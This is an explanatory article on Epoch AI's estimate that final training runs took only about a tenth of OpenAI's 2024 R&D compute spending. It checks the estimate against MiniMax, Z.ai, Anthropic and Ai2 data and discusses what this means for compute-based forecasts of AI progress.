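# Epoch AI's finding that frontier AI companies spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs

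## How Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $7 billion in 2024 on computing power, or compute. AI companies use compute to train models, run them for customers, and do the research that leads to new ones. Epoch AI estimated that about $5 billion of OpenAI's spending went to research and development, including about $500 million for the training runs that produced its released models. Public discussion tends to focus on training runs for individual models, such as GPT-4.5, but these made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute.

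Epoch AI is an independent nonprofit institute, founded in 2021, that keeps public databases on AI models, chips, data centers and companies. It published the estimate in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, a "data insight", which is its term for a short, visual investigation of one question. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) lists the piece among Epoch's most popular short work of the year. The spending figures come from Epoch's dataset on AI companies. You, Croxton and colleagues (2025), who compiled the dataset, rate a figure "confident" when it has an official source and "likely" when it rests on credible news reports with insider sources (*AI Companies Documentation*). The evidence on OpenAI's compute budget came from the press.

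### Kinds of compute

The final training run is the one that directly produces the released version of a model. Engineers first do many trial runs, often called "derisking runs", to find out whether a design works before they commit a large cluster of chips to it. R&D compute includes research, experiments and all training, including final runs. Inference means running a trained model, mostly to answer customers' requests, though researchers also run models to produce training data or test ideas.

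The finding is about the final-run share, which is spending on final training runs divided by total spending on R&D compute. All other R&D compute is called "experiments", though it includes much more than experiments in the ordinary sense, such as whole models that OpenAI trained but did not release.

Epoch AI's estimate is in dollars, but compute can also be measured in other units. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one AI chip for one hour. The share of compute that goes to experiments could be different if counted in FLOP, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do.

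### The total

OpenAI owned almost no AI chips in 2024. It rented nearly all its compute in Microsoft's data centers, so Epoch AI could use OpenAI's cloud bills for the year to measure its compute spending. The estimate excludes the cost of building the data centers, which Microsoft paid.

In September 2024 OpenAI gave financial documents to prospective investors, and journalists saw them. Epoch AI took three figures for 2024 from reports in The Information and The New York Times: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over "multiple years", meaning that the cost was spread over several years' accounts. Epoch AI wanted the amount OpenAI spent in 2024, not the accounting charge, so it assumed the $1 billion was half of a cost spread over two years and doubled it to $2 billion. Training and research together come to $5 billion,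 and inference brings the total to $6.8 billion.

The two-year amortization period is a guess. In a footnote to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI says that the meaning of the research item is not entirely clear and that it chose two years "for simplicity". It adds that companies typically amortize chips over several years, which is true of companies that buy chips but seems odd for one that rents them. OpenAI may have had its own convention. Siegler, in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*, noticed that OpenAI's profit projections also seemed to spread the cost of training over years.

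On a two-year schedule, the 2024 charge would include half of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2023. Doubling the charge therefore gives the exact 2024 outlay only if OpenAI spent nothing on research compute in 2023. If it spent $500 million that year, the 2024 outlay was $1.5 billion, not $2 billion.

The documents list training and research separately, but Epoch AI added them together as R&D compute because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company distinguished them. For example, OpenAI's accountants could have filed a trial run for GPT-4.5 under either heading. Combining the two loses some detail but avoids relying on a distinction that OpenAI never explained.

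### The final runs

Epoch AI had no reported figure for spending on final training runs, so it estimated the cost of each model separately. It included the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025. This period is one quarter later than the 2024 spending period because a company trains a model some months before the public sees it. The important models were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and the December preview of o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

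GPT-4.5 was by far the largest. Epoch AI knew more about the chips behind it than about the number of operations, so it multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and by the hourly rent. It gave each input a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

- 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate;
- 90 to 165 days, on the view that the run probably began in May and ended in September;
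- $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, around an industry rate of about $2.

The natural middle of such a range is the geometric midpoint, the square root of the low end times the high end. The midpoints are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which give 185 million GPU-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The run costs $130 million if all three inputs are at the low end and $1.19 billion if all three are at the high end. Each extreme has less than a one-in-ten chance, because three separate guesses would have to miss in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each input follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios), there is an 80% chance that the cost was between about $205 million and $750 million. Epoch AI has also given two looser figures. Its article on GPT-5 uses $200 million, just below that interval, as an illustration for the main phase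 of GPT-4.5's training. A footnote gives a figure inside the interval, a little below the $500 million or so that it gives for xAI's Grok 4 model.

For the other models Epoch AI started from operations and converted them to dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a follow-up that extends the comparison to the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, print the formula:

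cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can perform, which is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for an H100 at the usual precision. No training run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves. The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

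Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o, for example, took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a geometric midpoint of 2.2 × 10²⁵. At an assumed utilization of 30 percent, one H100 performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes 21 million GPU-hours and costs about $44 million at $2.12 per GPU-hour. Thirty percent is a moderate choice for OpenAI, since Denain and Wu allowed 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training on the H800, a chip with the peak speed of an H100 but slower memory and connections. At 15 percent, the cost would double to $89 million, still less than a quarter of the midpoint for GPT-4.5.

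The same arithmetic, with the same utilization and price, covers the rest of the list:

| Model or group | Epoch AI's range | Cost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | chips, days and price | $390 million |
| GPT-4o | 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $44 million |
| Sora Turbo | 1 × 10²⁴ to 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $20 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 × 10²⁴ to 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $6 million |
| Other models, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o | $4 million |
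| o-series reasoning models | 1% to 30% of their base models | $3 million |

The estimated costs of the reasoning models are low because OpenAI presumably built them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and only the additional training counts. The estimates for the final training runs add up to about $470 million. Denain and Wu give roughly $500 million for the original estimate and a final-run share of 9.6 percent, which corresponds to $480 million of the $5 billion. GPT-4.5 accounts for more than four fifths of the total, so the total depends mostly on how well Epoch AI judged the cluster and the summer training period for that model.

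### How far the inputs could be wrong

Final runs would have to cost $2.5 billion to make up half of R&D compute spending, which is over twice the high-end figure for GPT-4.5. Even with every model in the table at the top of its range and every GPU-hour at $3, the total is about $1.8 billion, or 37 percent of R&D compute spending. It reaches about $2.5 billion only if utilization on the smaller models also falls to 15 percent. The estimate of one tenth is imprecise, but it could be several times too low and final runs would still account for less than half of R&D compute spending.

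The finding does not depend much on the guess about amortization. With a one-year schedule, R&D compute was $4 billion, and final training runs made up 12 percent of it. With a three-year schedule, the figures are $6 billion and 8 percent. Excluding the research item leaves only the $3 billion that OpenAI itself labeled as training, and the final-run share is still only 16 percent.

The investor documents are a weaker part of the estimate. They date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024. If capacity rose smoothly, nearly two fifths of the year's chip-hours fell in that last quarter.

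Better evidence on actual spending arrived in 2026. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reported that OpenAI's research and development expense for 2024 was $7.81 billion, based on audited accounts that the Financial Times independently verified. That figure covers all R&D expenses, so compute spending must have been lower, which is consistent with the $5 billion estimate. In 2025, $10.59 billion of the $19.18 billion R&D expense went to Microsoft. Applying the same proportion to 2024 gives a rough guess of $4.3 billion for compute, which would make the final-run share 11 percent. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, preferred to reserve judgment on leaked figures until OpenAI publishes its own. That is fair, though audited accounts are still more reliable than a forecast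 for investors.

The chip counts allow a check that doesn't rely on OpenAI's financial records. If OpenAI's computing capacity grew smoothly from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents, it had about 1.9 billion chip-hours in 2024. The final runs in the table used about 220 million. If R&D had the same share of chip-hours as it had of the $6.8 billion, final runs took about 16 percent of R&D compute, compared with Epoch AI's 9.6 percent. The difference comes from the price per chip-hour. Dividing $6.8 billion by 1.9 billion hours gives $3.60 an hour, above the whole range that Epoch AI used to price GPT-4.5. Perhaps OpenAI did pay that much, in which case the final runs cost more than Epoch AI thought. ForkLog, relaying TechCrunch's sources, reports that OpenAI paid for most of its training compute with credits from Microsoft, which may not have been valued at the market rate. Alternatively,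 the spending total may be too high or the chip count too low. A range of 8 to 16 percent seems to describe the result better than 9.6 percent.

The match between spending and releases is approximate too. OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024 and may have paid for part of its training in 2023. Conversely, Epoch counts any model that OpenAI trained in late 2024 and released after March 2025 among the experiments. One overlooked run as large as GPT-4.5 would raise final training runs' share of compute spending from about 10 to about 17 percent.

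The published figures differ most on inference. Epoch AI defended the $1.8 billion figure by noting that it implied a plausible margin of 50 percent on revenue of about $3.7 billion. But in November 2025 Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI had spent $3.77 billion on inference at Microsoft in 2024, which would leave no margin. The Information had earlier estimated $4 billion, based on a source's account of a cluster with more than 80 percent of its chips serving ChatGPT (quoted in Willison 2024). The audited accounts put the entire cost of revenue at $2.65 billion, which is more than the $1.8 billion but less than the leaked inference bill alone. Some of that bill may have been inference for OpenAI's own research, booked under R&D, but this is conjecture.

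Customer inference is not part of R&D compute, so it does not directly affect the share used for final training runs. It does affect the stronger claim in the data insight's title, that most of *all* OpenAI's compute went to experiments.

| Amortization assumed | R&D compute | Final-run share | Experiments as share of all compute, inference at $1.8 billion | The same, inference at $3.77 billion |
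|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $4 billion | 12% | 61% | 45% |
| Two years | $5 billion | 9.6% | 66% | 52% |
| Three years | $6 billion | 8% | 71% | 57% |

If the extra inference spending was part of the $5 billion rather than an addition to it, experiments would fall to 38 percent of all compute, while the final-run share would rise only to 16 percent. The title could therefore well be wrong even if the finding about final runs is right. In September 2026, Epoch AI still held that R&D took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than in 2025, when R&D and inference were roughly even. Epoch AI's total also leaves out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI thought this amount was significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own inference spending. Including it would further lower the experiments' share of the total.

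### What the remainder contains

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on experiments by subtracting about $500 million from $5 billion, rather than by measuring it directly. The remaining $4.5 billion includes trial runs, synthetic data (training text that a model writes), basic research and unreleased models, as well as the cost of failed jobs and idle chips. Any error in either of the two original figures also affects the remainder. Epoch AI's year-end summary says this compute went to experiments and not to "inference or training runs", which overstates the finding because the remainder also includes full training runs of unreleased models.

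A commenter on an online forum objected that the estimate therefore reveals little about fundamental research, meaning speculative work that may take many years to prove useful, rather than research that a company can quickly turn into a product. The commenter asked whether "unreleased models" included GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Under Epoch AI's rule, the category included any work on GPT-5 that OpenAI paid for in 2024.

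The objection is correct, and OpenAI's own labels make it somewhat stronger. The documents list $3 billion of the $5 billion as the cost of training models. Subtracting the final runs leaves about $2.5 billion of training compute, more than the $1 billion to $2 billion labeled as research. If the labels mean roughly what they appear to mean, more than half of the $4.5 billion spent outside the final runs went to work on particular models, much of it presumably close to a product. The $4.5 billion is not a measure of OpenAI's investment in basic science.

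But the objection does not change the final-run share, which is calculated from only the total and the cost of the released models' final runs. The share would be the same if OpenAI had spent all the rest on trial runs for GPT-4.5. The commenter also asked what fraction of GPT-4.5's full cost went to its final run, whether 90 percent or 10. That can't be determined from Epoch AI's figures, because OpenAI's documents, as the press reported them, did not break down trial-run spending by model.

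## What company filings and open projects show

The estimate for OpenAI covers one company in one year and depends on press reports. Better data became available in January 2026, when the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares to the public in Hong Kong. Each had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company's finances to investors, and both disclosed their spending on R&D compute. The two companies also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate what the final runs had cost and what share of R&D compute spending they made up.

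### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute from October 2024 through September 2025. Z.ai spent $216 million from July 2024 through June 2025. As in the OpenAI estimate, Denain and Wu matched this spending to models released one quarter later. They took the number of operations used to train each model mostly from Epoch's database and converted them to dollars. Where a company had disclosed too little about a model, they used a range of values.

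Denain and Wu then ran a simulation of 50,000 draws. Each draw picks a price per GPU-hour and a utilization level, along with an operation count for each poorly documented model. It then calculates the resulting final-run share. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the share is. Within a draw, every model gets the same price and utilization, because Denain and Wu regarded these as conditions of the market or the period. This makes the intervals wider than separate draws would, since a price that is too high for one model is too high for all of them and the errors can't cancel out.

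The final-run share was 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent for OpenAI. Uncertainty about price and utilization alone gives a 90 percent interval from about half the central figure to about double, so Z.ai's share could be from 6 to 24 percent. MiniMax's interval is wider because its estimate depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that the model's final run cost $18 million, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $51 million. Including the uncertainty in price and utilization, MiniMax's share ranges from roughly a tenth to a half.

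Denain and Wu say Hailuo 02 used about 40 percent of MiniMax's training compute for 2025. Its share in dollars seems higher, since 22.6 percent of $141 million is only $32 million. They defend the estimate by saying that Hailuo brought in 32.7 percent of MiniMax's revenue and that companies tend to spend more on training their commercially important models. This argument is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of what a particular run cost.

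Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's R&D compute that went to final runs falls to about 12 percent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but left its trial runs and other research in the denominator. If Hailuo took a third of MiniMax's R&D compute, in line with its share of revenue, the figure for the remaining models would be about 18 percent.

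The spending totals are more certain than the final-run estimates, but they have problems too. A separate Epoch AI breakdown, also based on the prospectuses, puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025. That is slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for four quarters, so both can be right only if they use different definitions of R&D compute. If MiniMax spent at the same rate in the last quarter of 2024, its four-quarter total was $189 million, and final runs made up 17 percent of it.

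For Z.ai, the breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves $33 million for the previous half-year. If spending rose that steeply, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed lag between spending and release. Moving the spending period one quarter earlier would cut the total to perhaps $140 million and raise the final-run share to about 19 percent.

Chip ownership is a smaller issue. ChinaTalk reported from the prospectus that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, so its cloud bills should cover all its R&D compute. Z.ai owns and leases some equipment, but its disclosed figure covers only fees to outside suppliers, so its true R&D compute was somewhat higher and its final-run share somewhat lower.

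The article also gives inconsistent figures for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Chips do less arithmetic per hour in this stage because much of the work is inference. Denain and Wu put utilization at 5 to 20 percent in the main text but at 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The inconsistency remained in the version on Epoch's site on April 30, 2026, and in their Substack copy on May 2.

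A reinforcement learning operation costs about three times as much at the geometric midpoint of the appendix's range as at the midpoint of the main text's. The effect on the shares depends on how much reinforcement learning went into the models. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of all operations, switching from the main text's range to the appendix's would make the final runs about 44 percent more expensive. Z.ai's share would then rise from 12 to 18 percent if the simulation had used the main text's range and the appendix's was right, or fall to 8.5 percent if it had used the appendix's and the main text's was right.

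Denain and Wu conclude that the OpenAI result was "not a fluke". The evidence for Z.ai supports this well, since none of these corrections brings its share near half. MiniMax's share is probably below half too, but an unusually expensive Hailuo run could put it above. The three estimates also use the same method and similar assumptions about prices, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

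### Dollars and operations

All three shares measure spending. A company that rents a chip pays for every hour, whether or not the chip is busy. Experiments waste more of the rented time than final runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug them, and chips sit idle between runs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations, so final runs make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

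The size of the difference depends on how efficiently experiments use chips compared with final runs. If *s* is the final-run share in dollars and *r* is the utilization of experiments divided by that of final runs, then, with the same chips and prices for both,

final-run share of operations = *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*)

No company has published *r*, but the formula shows how low it would have to be to overturn the finding:

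| Company | Share of dollars | Share of operations if *r* is one half | Share of operations if *r* is one quarter | *r* at which final runs reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 18% | 30% | 0.11 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22% | 36% | 0.14 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 37% | 54% | 0.29 |

Denain and Wu's assumptions about utilization give a rough idea of how inefficient experiments might be. In the main text, the midpoint of the range for reinforcement learning is a little under half the midpoint for the main phase of training. If experiments were as inefficient as reinforcement learning, final runs would still make up less than half of operations at all three companies. Under the appendix's range, the ratio is about 0.14, and final runs would make up well over half of MiniMax's operations and about half of Z.ai's. That is an extreme case, because experiments also include a good deal of ordinary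 training. Still, the claim that experiments outweigh final runs is safer when compute is measured in dollars than in FLOP.

### Anthropic's spending

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is much closer to OpenAI in size than either Chinese company is. Epoch AI used reports in The Information to break down Anthropic's 2025 spending. Of $9.7 billion in total expenses, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch counted as R&D compute. The company's reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue meant that providing its service cost $2.7 billion, and Epoch assumed that all of this went to inference. By these estimates, R&D made up 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. Epoch calls the estimates "somewhat speculative" because nobody outside the company knew how it had defined the categories.

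Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided firmer figures. A company must file this form before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic filed it on October 26, and the cover states that the information is not complete and may change. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026.

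These numbers support the total in Epoch's breakdown. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took Anthropic's 2025 revenue from the filing. It was $4.6 billion, close to the $4.5 billion that Epoch used. His quarterly ratios of compute to revenue imply that Anthropic spent about $1.4 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2025 and $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If spending grew smoothly in between, the total for 2025 was about $6.7 billion, close to the $6.8 billion sum of Epoch's two compute figures.

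How the total was divided is less certain. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of the $8.9 billion went to R&D and, by estimate, less than a third went to serving customers. A third of the bill is just under $3 billion, or 18 percent of the half-year's revenue of $16.3 billion. The margin after paying for customers' compute would therefore be at least 82 percent, which is consistent with the 85 percent reported by Palazzolo in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If the 85 percent measures the same thing over the same period, serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or 27 percent of the compute bill. R&D would then account for up to 73 percent, or less if Anthropic assigned some compute to other purposes.

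Anthropic's total R&D expense can't be used as a measure of its R&D compute spending. R&D World puts the total at $9.74 billion for the half-year, which is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute, so it must include other costs, presumably mainly salaries.

These figures are far below Epoch's for 2025, when inference apparently cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue rather than 18 or less. Anthropic may have become that much more efficient, or raised its prices relative to the compute it uses. The 40 percent margin may also have included costs besides customer inference, in which case Epoch's estimate of inference in 2025 is too high. The filing supports the total in Epoch's breakdown better than the split.

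Price differences complicate the split further. In an amended filing, Anthropic reported $9.9 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic pays significantly more for this compute than for comparable compute under multi-year contracts. If Anthropic used the more expensive chips mainly to serve customers, customers' share of the bill would be larger than their share of chip-hours, and if it used them mainly for research, customers' share of the bill would be smaller.

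Outsiders can't easily correct for this. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) criticize Anthropic for not disclosing how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it with computing power and sell access to its models.

None of these figures separates final runs from experiments. The reported split is between R&D and serving customers, and final runs are part of R&D. A high R&D share is therefore compatible with any split between final runs and experiments, so Anthropic's accounts neither confirm nor contradict Epoch's finding about OpenAI. Suppose R&D compute cost about $6 billion, two thirds of the first-half bill. For final runs to make up half of that, they would have had to cost $3 billion, enough to pay for about 320,000 H100s running continuously for six months at $2.12 per GPU-hour. That is five times the midpoint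 estimate of the cluster for GPT-4.5, but the reported figures don't rule it out.

The companies for which Epoch has estimated both shares also show that one is a poor guide to the other:

| Company | R&D share of compute spending | Final-run share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 74% (2024) | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | 79% (first three quarters of 2025) | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | 95% (first half of 2025) | 12.3% |
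| Anthropic | 60% (2025) | no estimate |

Z.ai's 95 percent R&D share of compute spending mostly reflects how little it spent on inference for customers, $9 million compared with $183 million on R&D compute. A company with few users will have a high R&D share however it divides its research budget.

### Measured costs at an open project

A developer that logs its own jobs can measure both development and final training directly. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, did this for a series of its language models, and Morrison and colleagues reported the results in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025). The models had between 20 million and 13 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model uses to process each piece of text. Ai2 trained them on up to 5.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of words.

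Morrison and colleagues studied the carbon emissions and water use of a whole project, including the development work that most companies leave out when they report on a model. They found that development had about 50 percent of the environmental impact of the final training runs. The final runs therefore accounted for about 67 percent of the combined impact, compared with Epoch's final-run share of 10 percent for OpenAI.

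Part of the conflict comes from the units. Ai2's environmental costs depend largely on electricity, and an idle chip uses much less electricity than a busy one although it costs the same to rent. Experiments would therefore look smaller at OpenAI too if they were measured by electricity. But this effect is too small to explain the whole conflict. Morrison and colleagues found that power use during training varied between about 15 and 85 percent of the hardware's maximum. Even if every chip that OpenAI used for experiments had drawn 15 percent and every chip in a final run 85 percent, final runs would have accounted for only about 38 percent of the electricity.

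A more important difference is what the two studies count as development. Ai2 measured the work that led to a particular series of models, while Epoch's total for OpenAI also includes basic research and unreleased models. OpenAI's accounts don't show how much of a model's own development cost goes into its final run. Ai2's figure comes closer to showing this, and for its models the share was about two thirds. The share for GPT-4.5 could be similar without any change in Epoch's estimate for the company as a whole.

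Scale probably matters as well. Ai2's largest run took at most about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, which is a fiftieth of the midpoint estimate for GPT-4o. A laboratory working at that size can adopt methods that others have tested and published, so it may need fewer trials. Ai2's records are the most direct measurement of the three kinds of evidence, but they come from the kind of project least like OpenAI. The prospectuses describe commercial companies and give reliable totals for R&D compute, but the cost of the final runs has to be estimated from outside sources. Anthropic's filing covers a company comparable in size to OpenAI, but its figures only separate research from customer use.

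## What the finding changes in forecasts based on compute

Many forecasts of AI progress start from the compute of the largest training runs. A forecaster plots the number of operations used in each record-setting run on a logarithmic scale, fits a straight line and extends it. The forecaster then uses earlier models to estimate what a model trained with the projected compute could do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the compute of the largest runs has grown four to five times a year, though it has little data on closed models since early 2025.

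Final runs suit this method because outsiders can estimate them one by one. But if they take only about a tenth of R&D compute, the line follows a small part of what a company does. The compute in a company's final runs is a product of three things:

final-run compute = total compute × R&D share of total × final-run share

Only the first depends on how many chips the company has. The other two are decisions about how to use those chips, and changing either can alter the slope of the trend.

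### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. GPT-5 broke this pattern, and Epoch AI argued that the model's final training run very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which came out only months earlier.

The explanation is post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a huge body of text (pre-training). Until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, and these techniques made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that a developer using them could cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. For example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new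 techniques could match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the old ones.

Development did not get cheaper along with the final run, because the new techniques needed a lot of testing. Epoch AI estimated from projections that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Later figures roughly agree. The press reported a $16 billion cloud bill for 2025, of which R&D's half is $8 billion, and R&D payments to Microsoft came to $10.6 billion. R&D compute spending therefore grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 while the flagship model's final run shrank. If all the final runs of 2025 together still cost $500 million, their share of R&D compute spending fell from about 10 percent to between 5 and 6 percent.

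Anyone who judged OpenAI's resources by the training compute of its flagship models would have seen a decline, which Epoch AI expected to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that it would soon match pre-training compute. Further growth would then require larger final runs, so Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

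### Growth in company spending

Total compute spending has kept rising. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), Josh You estimated that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

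Spending doesn't track computing power exactly, because prices change. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent that year. At that rate, four times the money buys only about three times as many hours on the same chips. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense also rose from 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter to 58 percent in the third, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), and about half of the third-quarter bill was for the expensive short-term contracts. Better chips counteract higher prices. OpenAI's data center power tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its computing power quadrupled each year.

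Like Anthropic's filing, these totals don't show what share of compute went to final training runs, and R&D compute can grow at a different rate from the total. OpenAI's total compute spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.4. By the same figures, its R&D compute grew by a factor of only 1.6, because serving customers took a larger share. A forecaster who multiplies the compute of the last known final run by the growth in total spending assumes that R&D's share of the total and the final run's share of R&D both stay fixed.

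### What a company could gain by reallocating

If a company with OpenAI's 2024 budget raised the share it spent on final training runs from 10 to 50 percent, that spending would rise fivefold, from $500 million to $2.5 billion, without any more chips. The company couldn't repeat this increase, because going from 50 to 100 percent would only double the spending.

If budgets triple each year, a factor of five equals about a year and a half of growth (log 5 ÷ log 3 = 1.46). If they quadruple each year, as Anthropic's do, it equals 14 months. The gain also depends on the share of compute that final training runs start with. The evidence on OpenAI fits a share of 8 to 16 percent, and raising that to 50 percent equals between 12 and 20 months of growth if budgets triple each year.

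A company could also spread the shift over several years, which would be harder to notice. If its R&D compute tripled each year while the final-run share rose from 10 to 50 percent over three years, the compute used in final runs would grow about fivefold a year. That is close to the historical trend, so forecasters would see no slowdown until the share stopped rising and growth dropped to threefold a year.

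Under the fixed budget, experiments would lose $2 billion of their $4.5 billion, or 44 percent. The company would have fewer trial runs, less synthetic data, and less research toward later models. It would train a much larger model with methods it had tested less.

### Why a slowdown could count twice

Compute at the leading companies can't grow faster than the world's supply forever. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considered a case in which they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *New global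 AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Financing may also limit growth, although Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that it is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

A slowdown in compute growth would limit the size of final training runs. If better algorithms come from experiments, it would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes each operation more useful. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the consequences for "time horizon", a measure of AI progress from the research organization METR. Time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50 percent reliability. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

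Their model has two parts:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at about 0.45. λ measures how strongly extra compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Ho and Whitfill earlier estimated λ ÷ β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. Growth means the slope on a logarithmic plot, so halving it turns a yearly quadrupling into a yearly doubling. The second equation holds only in the long run, but with compute growing this fast, algorithmic progress takes only months to close half the gap to its new pace.

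If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth is proportional to theirs. If compute growth halves, the horizon's growth also halves, and the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. On the same numbers, compute contributed 1 unit of growth before the slowdown and algorithms contributed 0.95. A forecaster who treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute would halve only compute's contribution, which reduces total growth from 1.95 to 1.45, and would predict a doubling every 9.4 months. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of about three weeks' work requires seven doublings, which would take five and a half years on this forecast and more than eight if algorithmic progress is linked to compute.

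Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then reach one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 rather than 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slowdown.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute along roughly straight lines of similar slope on a logarithmic plot, with some flattening at the top. They don't consider this evidence decisive, and it bears only on the first equation. They assumed that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute because the assumption was plausible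 and simple.

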